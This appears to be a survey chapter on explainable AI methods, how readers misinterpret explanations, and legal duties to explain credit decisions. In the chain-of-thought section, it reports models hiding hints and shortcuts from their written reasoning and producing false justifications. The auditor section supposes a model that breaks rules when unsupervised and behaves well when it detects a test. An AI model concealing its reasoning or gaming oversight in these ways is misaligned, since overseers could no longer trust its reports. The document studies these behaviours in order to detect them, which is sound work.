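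Meta-explanation is a harder case because the label mixes content with method. Spectral relevance analysis clusters finished heatmaps, while TCAV tests a concept that the user has chosen. Clustering can miss a cue that leaves similar heatmaps, and TCAV can report a strong effect for a step that no real input could produce, as it did for "has savings" in the loan network. It would be clearer to treat "patterns across many cases" as a kind of content and to name the procedure, clustering or a concept test, separately.

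Activation maximisation changes the input to explain a learned representation, and the search for a counterfactual works in much the same way. Starting from Ada's application, the bank's developer could adjust income and savings until h₂ was as active as possible, or until the score fell below 1.5. The first search shows what h₂ responds to, and the second shows which changes would lose Ada the loan. Because similar procedures can answer different questions, this case supports classifying procedure and question on separate axes. Activation maximisation seems out of place only if "perturbation" is taken to mean "explains one prediction".

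### Attribution to features, training data and components

Zhang and colleagues cover influential examples, a gap in the 2019 framework, by comparing three research communities that have worked mostly separately. One scores input features, another scores training examples, and a third scores *components*, which are the neurons, layers or larger circuits inside a model. In their view, all three apply the same techniques to different objects.

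| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove items directly | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over all combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use a gradient | Gradient times input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
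| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

*Datamodels* apply LIME's idea to training data. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts each model's output based on which examples were in its subset. *TracIn* resembles integrated gradients, but follows the path of training instead of a path between two inputs. At each step it compares the gradient for a training example with the gradient for the case being explained, then adds up the results.

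Leave-one-out gives little credit to a training example that has a duplicate, just as occlusion gives little credit to a feature that another feature can replace. Shapley values help in both cases because they also consider combinations that leave out the substitute. With n training examples, however, there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each would need a newly trained model.

A technique can be more reliable for one object than for another. Removing Ada's features one at a time gave 1 for income and 0 for savings, which didn't add up to her score of 2. Removing the neurons one at a time works better. Without h₁ her score would fall from 2 to −1, and without h₂ it would rise to 3, so h₁ gets 3 and h₂ gets −1. These add up to 2 because the score is h₁ − h₂. Neuron Shapley would give the same values.

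The comparison is most useful to people who design methods, since a shortcut or a test developed for one object may work for another. It is less helpful to people who need an explanation, because the object matters more to them than the technique. Ben, for example, wants to know about his income and savings, while a developer looking for a bad record needs the training data.

Component attribution adds a new kind of explanation to the 2019 list. Knowing that h₂ lowered Ada's score by 1 point is different from knowing that h₂ responds to totals above 2. Zhang and colleagues' three columns do not cover the second kind of knowledge, which the 2019 framework calls learned representations. They also do not cover counterfactuals, because a counterfactual is a changed input and not a set of scores.

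### Recording the steps behind an explanation

Zhong objects to classifications in general, arguing that a label for a whole method hides the steps between the evidence and the reader. GFGE gives each step one of five roles. The steps for Ben's counterfactual could be as follows.

| Role | Step | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | Ask which features Ben could change | His savings can change; his income is fixed for now |
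| Model interpretation | None needed | – |
| Post-hoc analysis | Search for the smallest sufficient change | He needs savings of 0.5 |
| Output interpretation | Run the network on income 1 and savings 0.5 | The score is 1.5, enough for approval |
| Aggregation | Write the letter | "With savings of 0.5, you would have got the loan" |

The order can vary, and a method can use the same role more than once. Each claim has a record of its source, the step that produced it, the earlier claims it depends on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. The last step may select and reword claims but may not add new ones. If the letter also said that Ben could easily save that much, Zhong would mark the claim as unresolved unless the bank had evidence for it.

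This classification distinguishes explanations that other schemes group together. "Approve if income and savings total at least 1.5" and "approve if income is at least 1" are both short, readable rules. The developer can derive the first from the network's equations, so it comes from model interpretation. The second came from fitting a one-question tree to nine applicants, so it is post-hoc analysis and may be wrong for other applicants.

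GFGE also shows a weak step in spectral relevance analysis, where the program finds a cluster but a person decides that its images share a watermark. Zhong considers a mapping incomplete if it relies on someone's unstated judgement, so the analyst would have to record the reason for that decision.

GFGE's listed inputs include the model and the cases to be explained but not the training data, which would have to be added to cover influence functions. There is also little evidence that the scheme works in practice. Zhong coded three methods in detail to compare GFGE with two other schemes, without a second coder or a test with users.

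### Explanations that models write about themselves

Language models can write reasons for their own answers. A *reasoning model* writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers, and most chatbots will justify an answer afterwards if asked. Either text can count as an explanation of one prediction, but it belongs to none of the 2019 method families, because producing it doesn't involve fitting a surrogate, changing the input, tracing the score or comparing many explanations. Natural language autoencoders also produce text, but they use a separately trained copy of the model to generate it from the original model's activations.

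Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability in terms of the "details and reasons a model gives to make its functioning clear" to an audience. This definition includes self-explanations, but it may be too broad, because a clear but false reason would satisfy it. Dhar and colleagues leave out self-explaining models. Zhong treats a model's account of itself as another output whose claims need evidence. If the bank had a language model write Ben's letter from the steps in the table, someone could check each sentence against the recorded steps. If the language model saw only his application and the refusal, it might write an equally convincing letter unrelated to the network's calculation.

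A chain of thought could be more trustworthy than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses its earlier working as input when it continues. Researchers can test whether that working includes what drove the answer. One test, reported in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note saying that a professor favoured one option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

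In a second experiment, Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Its reasoning usually gave an elaborate argument for the wrong answer instead.

These tests can understate how much written reasoning reveals, because a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. Also in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hints more complicated, so that models had to reason in order to use them. The models then revealed much more of what they were doing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model needed the text to get there.

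Training can weaken even that evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
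- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Shortcuts were probably becoming more common, although the model's reasoning suggested that they were becoming rarer. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

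Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding the penalty doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, since Anthropic's models left hints out of their reasoning without any such penalty. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when told to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that didn't exist when Google released the model.

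Omissions like these are easier to detect than false reasons. In the hint experiments, the researchers knew which cue had changed the answer and could look for it, but with an ordinary question nobody knows in advance what the reasoning should mention. Zhong points to FaithLM, a method that changes the input or the explanation to test whether a written reason tracks the model's behaviour, but warns that passing one such test doesn't make other explanations of the same type faithful.

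### What a classification can tell a user

A good classification lets a user see which question an explanation answers and what access is needed to produce it. An outside auditor who can only submit test applications to the bank can use LIME or search for counterfactuals, but can't use LRP, TCAV or influence functions. LIME's weights describe Ben's current score, not how to improve it, and a user who knows this will not read a weight of 0 on savings as advice against saving.

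No classification shows whether a particular explanation is true. Three versions of LRP gave Ada's income scores of 0, 1 and 1.33, but all six schemes would give them the same label. The label would also stay the same if a programming error swapped her income with her savings. GFGE comes closest to helping, because its records would show how each version treated the bias, but recording an assumption doesn't test it. Innani and colleagues use a separate term, *causal validity*, for whether changing a highlighted feature changes the prediction. Causal validity is a property of one explanation of one model, and it can change while the type of explanation stays the same. The written reasoning in Google's training run would have been classified the same way at the beginning, when it left out about one shortcut in nine, and at the end, when it left out more than one in three.

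## What readers conclude from explanations

An explanation's usefulness also depends on what its reader concludes from it. Samek and Müller assumed in 2019 that ordinary users need coarse explanations and developers need detailed ones, though they also accepted that people may misinterpret heatmaps. Later studies found that both groups still make mistakes when given these explanations.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists an income dataset, a trained model and one of two explanation tools. One was a popular SHAP program. The other displayed a model that is readable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had set up six common problems for the participants to find. For example, they had changed the age of some high earners to 38, so income seemed to jump at that age. One participant who saw the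 jump wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half misunderstood them completely, although everyone had access to a tutorial. About half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged to make the least important features look the most important. They had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. People who had worked with machine learning for longer were somewhat better at reading the charts and more cautious about using the model.

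### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied people without technical training. They trained a small neural network on credit data and presented it as a system for scoring requests for a higher credit card limit. Nine people who had once applied for a credit card looked at the case of a customer called Alex, who had a score of 31. They saw three explanations, one at a time:

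- SHAP scores for the features.
- A counterfactual for a higher score.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the researchers asked participants which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could do to reach a score of 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions. Participants usually read the information they were shown correctly, but they rarely noticed when it didn't contain the answer. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that assumption.

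| Explanation | Question it could not answer | What people assumed | People, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | What if this feature increased? | The sign and size of its score show the effect of changing it | 4 |
| SHAP scores | What could Alex do? | The signs show which way to change each feature | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most? | Those that have to change | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Did this feature help or hurt? | If it has to rise, it was hurting | 4 |
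| ICE curves | Which features mattered most? | Those with the steepest or most striking curves | 9 |
| ICE curves | Did this feature help or hurt? | Its position on the curve shows this | 6 |
| ICE curves | Is it the same for other customers? | Yes | 9 |

These assumptions are plausible but unreliable. One participant thought features with negative scores were too low and needed to increase. But a large number of missed payments could also have a negative score, and more missed payments would make things worse.

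The loan network shows how ICE curves can mislead readers. Ben has income 1 and no savings, and at that point his income and savings curves rise equally steeply. A reader who takes steepness for importance would conclude that income and savings contributed equally to his score of 1, but his Shapley values are 1 for income and 0 for savings. A reader who assumed that Ben's curves applied to Ada would expect more savings to raise her score too, but her savings curve is flat.

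### Why more explanations did not correct the mistakes

The researchers next showed participants a dashboard with all three explanations, which together contained the answers to all four questions. Many people still relied on whichever explanation they found most intuitive. One had used ICE curves to rank the features, and took a similar ranking in the SHAP scores as proof that the curves could be read this way. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP scores and ignored them.

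A chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question didn't reliably help either. One participant read about SHAP scores but still believed the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the right information but hadn't explained why the participant's earlier conclusion was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because, to keep things simple, they hide technical details that readers need to know which conclusions are valid. Nine interviews can show how people come to draw invalid conclusions, but not how common this is.

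### A guide to what an explanation cannot show

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and provides an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, each of whom saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. One group had only a short note about what the explanation showed. Another used a limited chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show but offered no alternative. The third group used the full chatbot. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

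Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help received | SHAP: unanswerable questions recognised | ICE: unanswerable questions recognised | SHAP: all ten questions correct | ICE: all ten questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 28.7% | 16.4% | 49.3% | 40.1% |
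| Limits stated | 49.7% | 34.3% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Limits stated, second explanation supplied | 65.7% | 60.6% | 76.0% | 72.0% |

The full guide raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 37 percentage points for SHAP and 44 for ICE. People also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. For SHAP, accuracy on those answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

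Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. Practice can't explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took similar amounts of time. Even with the full guide, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

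### Understanding, trust, reliance and accuracy

Understanding an explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to give a system the benefit of the doubt, from reliance, a willingness to depend on it. Researchers often measure reliance by how often people follow a system's advice. This doesn't measure accuracy, because following advice helps only when the advice is right. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice.

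Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. They had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Average confidence hardly changed when the answer appeared, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation.

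In two further experiments, the AI was right on exactly six questions out of ten. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often people follow the AI when it is right and correct it when it is wrong:

accuracy = 0.6 × (share followed when right) + 0.4 × (share corrected when wrong)

| Task and help received | Followed when right | Corrected when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, answer and AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
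| Visual puzzles, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions, answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, the differences between types of help were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, which came from a law school entrance test, AI-written explanations clearly improved accuracy. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than they can check a verbal account of a visual pattern. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's errors on these questions uncorrected.

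The explanation that people find easiest to understand isn't necessarily the most useful. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to judge loan applications with different kinds of help. Scores for individual features didn't significantly improve accuracy. People rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature scores, yet counterfactuals tended to improve their decisions. This improvement missed the researchers' threshold for significance, so it needs confirming.

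### Explained advice compared with a second opinion

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which 1,423 people had received AI advice, nearly always with an explanation; in one condition, they saw only the AI's answer and its stated accuracy. The study compared AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if the two disagree. It did not compare explained advice with unexplained advice across the 16 conditions.

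This procedure was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three conditions where it was less accurate came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the second person did little better than chance. The procedure also takes extra work, since it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets.

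One of the experiments does allow a direct comparison between explained and plain advice. 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions alone, then with the AI's advice, and finally with both the advice and an explanation. Adding the explanation did not make them more accurate than plain advice did, whereas the procedure with separate judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Because the clinicians saw the explanation last, some may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

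Berger and colleagues also measured how well people told good advice from bad, using

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often people accept correct advice that contradicts their own view, F is how often they accept wrong advice that does so, and z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell the difference. Across the ten datasets with plain advice, H was 34% and F was 20%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. Under-reliance was a serious problem here, since people rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. Explanations produced no clear overall improvement in d′.

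### The value of an explanation for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a particular person's decisions on a particular task. The method needs a list of possible actions, the possible facts of the case, and a number u(a, s) for how good action a is when the facts are s. The best average result without looking at individual cases is

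R₀ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

and the best average result for someone who makes perfect use of the information x about each case is

Rₓ = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | x]]

The difference, Rₓ − R₀, limits how much anyone could gain over the best blanket policy by using the information about each case.

Suppose a clerk at the bank makes the final decision on 100 applications, after seeing each form and the network's recommendation. The network recommends 50 applicants, of whom 80% would repay, and advises against the other 50, of whom 30% would. A repaid loan is worth 1 to the bank, an unpaid loan 0, and a refusal 0.5, because the bank can use the money elsewhere. Within each group, the clerk's mistakes are unrelated to whether an applicant would repay.

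| Decisions | Loans to the recommended 50 | Loans to the other 50 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone | 50 | 50 | 0.55 |
| Clerk without explanations | 30 | 10 | 0.57 |
| Clerk with explanations | 40 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Best possible | 50 | 0 | 0.65 |

The explanations are worth 0.61 − 0.57 = 0.04 to this clerk, half of the possible improvement. They would be worth nothing to a clerk who already made the best decisions. If they persuaded the clerk to lend to everyone, their value would be −0.02, even if the clerk now trusted the network more. Their value also depends on the task. If a refusal were worth only 0.2, lending to everyone would be the best policy, and even a clerk who understood each application perfectly could not do better.

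Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the case and the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it adds no information. Such explanations can therefore help only people who don't make full use of what they have. The method also requires a correct answer to compare decisions with, so it can measure the value of the clerk's explanations but not Ben's interest in knowing why the bank refused him.

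The researchers applied the method to earlier experiments in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and whether beer and book reviews were positive. For the hotel reviews, highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar examples raised it by 8. For the beer and book reviews, the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. People were poor at spotting fake reviews by themselves, so they had much to gain. Most explanations of the beer and book reviews added little to what people could already work out.

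However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights can't have taught people how the model worked. According to Berger and colleagues, the highlights appeared alongside the model's prediction, which was right 87% of the time, so they may have made people more willing to follow it.

Both reanalyses use these experiments, so they are not independent evidence. Guo and colleagues also cite a broader meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the results. An average across many tasks can still hide large gains on some of them, such as the gain on the logic questions.

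## Choosing an explanation for a given audience

How useful an explanation is depends on the decision its reader has to make, but much of the advice on choosing one starts from the reader's job. Tomsett and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom, and set out the roles people can have in relation to it. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found three roles in industry: model builders, model breakers and model consumers. Dhar and colleagues use four: developers, operators (such as doctors and bankers), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (such as patients and customers).

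Other researchers start from what people ask. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller wrote a *question bank*, a list of questions users might have about an AI system, and used it to interview 20 designers of AI products. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues turned this into a process in which users' questions determine the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They included a guide that matches typical questions with techniques, and tried the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. Paterakis and colleagues have since compiled 112 questions covering every stage of a project, from the data to the communication of results.

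### From a question to an explanation

The question-first approach can be combined with the 2019 framework in six steps:

1. Name the recipient and the decision they face.
2. Write down the question they need to answer to make that decision.
3. Choose the kind of content that answers it.
4. List the methods that produce this content with the access available.
5. Check the chosen explanation against the model.
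6. State what the explanation does not show.

The second step needs care because a question can be ambiguous. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) lists several standard questions, including how far an input can change while the prediction stays the same. For Ada, whose income and savings total 3, the answer depends on whether "prediction" means her score or her approval. Her score stays at 2 if the total falls by up to 1, but she is still approved if it falls by up to 1.5.

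The table covers steps 3 to 5 for six common questions. "Queries" means that it is enough to submit inputs and read the outputs.

| Question | Content | Possible method | Access needed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did this case score differently from a reference case? | Attribution with a stated baseline | Shapley values | Queries | Replace features with baseline values and rerun the model |
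| What would change the decision? | Counterfactual | Search over inputs | Queries | Run the model on the changed input |
| Which other cases get the same decision? | Rule with a stated range | Anchors | Queries | Try new cases that the rule covers |
| What strategies does the model use? | Patterns across many cases | Clustering of heatmaps | Usually internals | Add and remove the suspected cue |
| What does this activation encode? | Learned representation | Sparse or natural language autoencoder | Internals | Change the activation and watch the output |
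| Which records shaped this prediction? | Influential examples | Influence functions | Weights and training data | Retrain without those records |

Some questions don't belong in the table because no explanation method answers them. For example, someone who wants to know how often a model raises false alarms needs an error rate. If the available access to a model rules out every suitable method, it is more honest to say so than to offer an explanation that answers an easier question. Such an explanation is likely to mislead, because readers rarely notice that it doesn't answer the question they had.

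### Ben's refusal

Ben has to decide whether to apply again and what to do first. His question is what would have got him the loan, given that he can't raise his income for now. The counterfactual, savings of 0.5, answers it, and the bank can confirm it by running the network on the changed application. The letter could read:

"We added your income (1) and your savings (0). We approve loans when the total is at least 1.5. If your savings had been 0.5, we would have approved your loan."

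The letter's first two sentences are possible only because this network is simple. With a larger one, the bank would have to list the data it used and offer several counterfactuals. The letter should also say that the bank may change its rule before he applies again. The letter does not show that people with more savings are more likely to repay, or that 1.5 is a fair threshold.

Other kinds of explanation would help him less. Shapley values with an empty baseline could make saving look pointless, and an anchor wouldn't show how much more he needs. An explanation that identified an influential past borrower's default would give him nothing he could change.

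### What the law requires lenders to explain

In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), about the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract. The credit-scoring company had told her that it weighted certain data about her equally. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

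An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet the requirement. The explanation must instead cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can contest the decision. It must also account for any difference between the score the company reported to her and the one that led to the refusal.

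The Court accepts that it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, so counterfactuals are a strong candidate, as long as the person can also see which data the company used. Ben's letter provides both. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a surrogate that reaches the same score in a different way. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

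Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right when they are adversely affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring. They can request an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, notes that the right applies even when a human takes part in the decision. If a bank clerk decides after seeing the network's score, the explanation must therefore cover how the clerk used it. Attributions or counterfactuals could help explain the score, but the rest has to come from the bank's records.

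It is less clear when people can use this right. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left that date and Article 86 unchanged. But it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that the article has no practical effect before then. Systems already in service on that date will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so the right might never apply to an old, unaltered loan network.

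In the United States, by contrast, Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, has long required lenders that refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. A counterfactual doesn't identify a principal reason, because Ben could have got the loan with either more income or more savings. An attribution can, but only with a suitable baseline, because no factor counts against Ben when he is compared with an applicant who has nothing.

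The official commentary on Regulation B allows a bank to compare an applicant with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who scored at or just above the passing mark. Suppose the average applicant has income 1 and savings 1. Ben then falls short only on savings, so the bank would give savings as the reason. If those who just passed had an average income of 1.5 and no savings, he would fall short only on income. Either reason would be accurate, so it is important to choose the reference group before looking at individual cases.

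### A doctor weighing one diagnosis

A doctor sees a patient with a fever and a rash, and a model predicts measles rather than flu. She has to decide whether to accept the prediction, reject it or order a test. She needs to know how far to trust the model with patients like this one, and why it predicted measles rather than flu.

Answering the second question requires attributing the difference between the two scores to the symptoms. Suppose a fever adds 2 points to both diagnoses and a rash adds 1 point to measles alone, so measles scores 3 and flu scores 2.

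| What the attribution explains | Fever | Rash |
|---|---|---|
| The score for measles | 2 | 1 |
| The lead of measles over flu | 0 | 1 |

The first row makes the fever look like the main reason, although it did not help separate the two diagnoses. The second row points the doctor to the rash, which she can examine again. Samek and Müller drew this distinction between explaining a prediction as it stands and comparing two outcomes.

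Even so, the doctor should make her own diagnosis first, then see the model's answer with its error rate for similar patients, and only then the attribution. In the skin-lesion experiment that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, keeping the human and AI judgements separate helped more than adding explanations did. Before the hospital uses the attributions, its technical staff should check them by removing findings from test cases and rerunning the model. The display should include a note that a high score for the rash shows what the model responded to and is not evidence that the patient has measles.

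A counterfactual like the one that suited Ben is less suitable here, because the doctor isn't trying to change the model's output. It might show that a slight shift in one blood value would change the diagnosis, which means the case was close but doesn't establish whether the diagnosis is sound. A summary of the model's behaviour across thousands of patients may not apply to this patient, so it would suit the hospital or a drug regulator better than the doctor.

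### A developer looking for accidental cues

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release an image classifier that has a high test score. She wants to know whether it relies on any cue that will be missing or misleading in use, but she doesn't know what to look for. She can't start with TCAV, which needs a named concept, and a handful of heatmaps could easily miss a rare cue. More test images from the same source won't help either, because they will contain the same cue.

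She should cluster the heatmaps for each class, look at examples from every cluster, and write down each suspected cue. She should then add each cue to pictures that lack it and remove it from those that have it. If the scores change, she can compare the model's accuracy with and without the cue to see how much harm it does. Influence functions become useful after that, when she has particular errors to trace to the training data.

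Deciding whether a cue is accidental requires knowing how people will use the model. The classifier that recognised horses by a watermark also recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails. As Samek and Müller point out, a sailing boat may be on a trailer. Water might be an acceptable cue for a harbour monitoring system but not for a road camera.

Clustering can also miss a cue that appears in almost every picture of a class. Samek and Müller mention a network that had not learned to recognise dumbbells separately from the arms lifting them. If nearly all the dumbbell pictures include an arm, their heatmaps may form a single cluster, with no unusual group for the developer to notice. Activation maximisation can help here, because the artificial image it produces for the dumbbell class may include an arm. In her report, the developer should therefore list the classes and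 cues she examined, and should not claim that the model is free of accidental cues.

### An auditor of a language model

An auditor must advise whether a company may let a language model carry out office tasks by itself. Among other things, she needs to know whether the model breaks rules more often when it expects nobody to check. An explanation of a single answer can't settle this, because the question is about a difference in behaviour across many tasks.

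She can test it with queries alone, using counterfactual prompts. Suppose she gives the model 200 tasks in two versions, identical except that one includes a sentence saying staff will review the result. On 25 tasks, the model breaks a rule only in the version without the sentence, and on 5 only in the version with it. If the sentence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 3,000 such audits. She should report the difference and recommend against unsupervised use until the company has dealt with it.

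She needs access to the model's internals to find out why it happens. A natural language autoencoder could describe the activations in the 25 cases. If the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a lack of supervision, she could test that hypothesis by changing the activations accordingly and seeing whether the rule-breaking changes too. Outside auditors often lack this access, but regulators can sometimes compel it. The European Union's amending regulation allows its AI Office to order companies under its direct supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office can also appoint independent experts to help.

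Asking the model why it broke the rules, or reading its chain of thought, would be much quicker. But the models in Anthropic's tests usually didn't mention the hints that had changed their answers, so it would prove little if this model didn't mention supervision. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

Her report should state the limits of the paired test. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 98% chance of not appearing in 200. The model may also detect that both versions are tests and behave well in both, in which case finding no difference would not be reassuring.

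### Systems that reword explanations for each reader

Writing a separate explanation for every reader takes a lot of work, and researchers have begun to automate it. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, which turns one set of SHAP scores into different texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists. A shared record fixes the scores, the prediction and the patient's data. One language model plans the text for a given audience, another writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can send it back at most twice. In one case, the checking model caught an error in a draft for a patient, which listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for predicting a stroke although both had lowered the predicted score.

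The researchers tested XstrAI on predictions of diabetes and stroke. Three other language models ranked its texts against those of 11 alternatives. XstrAI ranked first for patients and clinicians, but for data scientists it ranked below two versions of a single prompt that simply named the audience. These models also matched every XstrAI text with its intended audience.

The content checks gave less encouraging results. The table compares XstrAI's texts for patients with those from the single-prompt method, run on two models. The last two columns are based on another language model's reading of the texts.

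| Text for patients | US school grade needed to read it | Direction of each feature's effect preserved | Patient's own values correctly stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Gemma | 10.4 | 99% | 97% |
| Single prompt, Qwen | 12.8 | 99% | 78% |
| XstrAI | 12.1 | 70% | 0% |

The version the judges liked best therefore preserved the least evidence. XstrAI is designed to leave out patients' values, but not the direction in which each factor counted. Some directions may have been obscured by vague wording rather than reversed, but in either case a patient can't learn which way the factor counted. The same check found that the texts for clinicians preserved every direction.

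XstrAI also changes the order of the features for patients. On average, features that patients can change, such as body mass index, moved up by 0.6 places, and the others moved down by 0.3. Musicco and colleagues defend this as a way to emphasise what patients can act on. However, a reader may assume the first factor is the most important, and a SHAP score doesn't show that losing weight would lower the prediction, let alone the risk of disease.

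Fifteen people also rated XstrAI's texts, five for each audience. The clinicians gave them 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.1 for trust, while lay volunteers standing in for patients gave 3.5 and 3.0. Nobody rated the alternatives or was tested on what they had understood, so these ratings don't show that the texts work better than simpler ones. The underlying models were also only 68% accurate for diabetes and 77% for stroke, which a doctor would need to know before reading any explanation of their predictions.

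*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that adapts explanations to the reader's state of mind as well as their role. COMPASS explains plans that assign tasks to robots and people, for example on a building site. It can't observe a reader's attention or understanding, so it estimates them from feedback and then chooses the tone, structure and level of detail most likely to succeed. A robotics engineer might get a shorter explanation late in a shift than at the start. Vázquez and colleagues tried the system with 32 people and describe the findings as initial insights. One risk is that COMPASS counts a reader's acceptance of an explanation as a success, and people can accept an explanation they have misunderstood.

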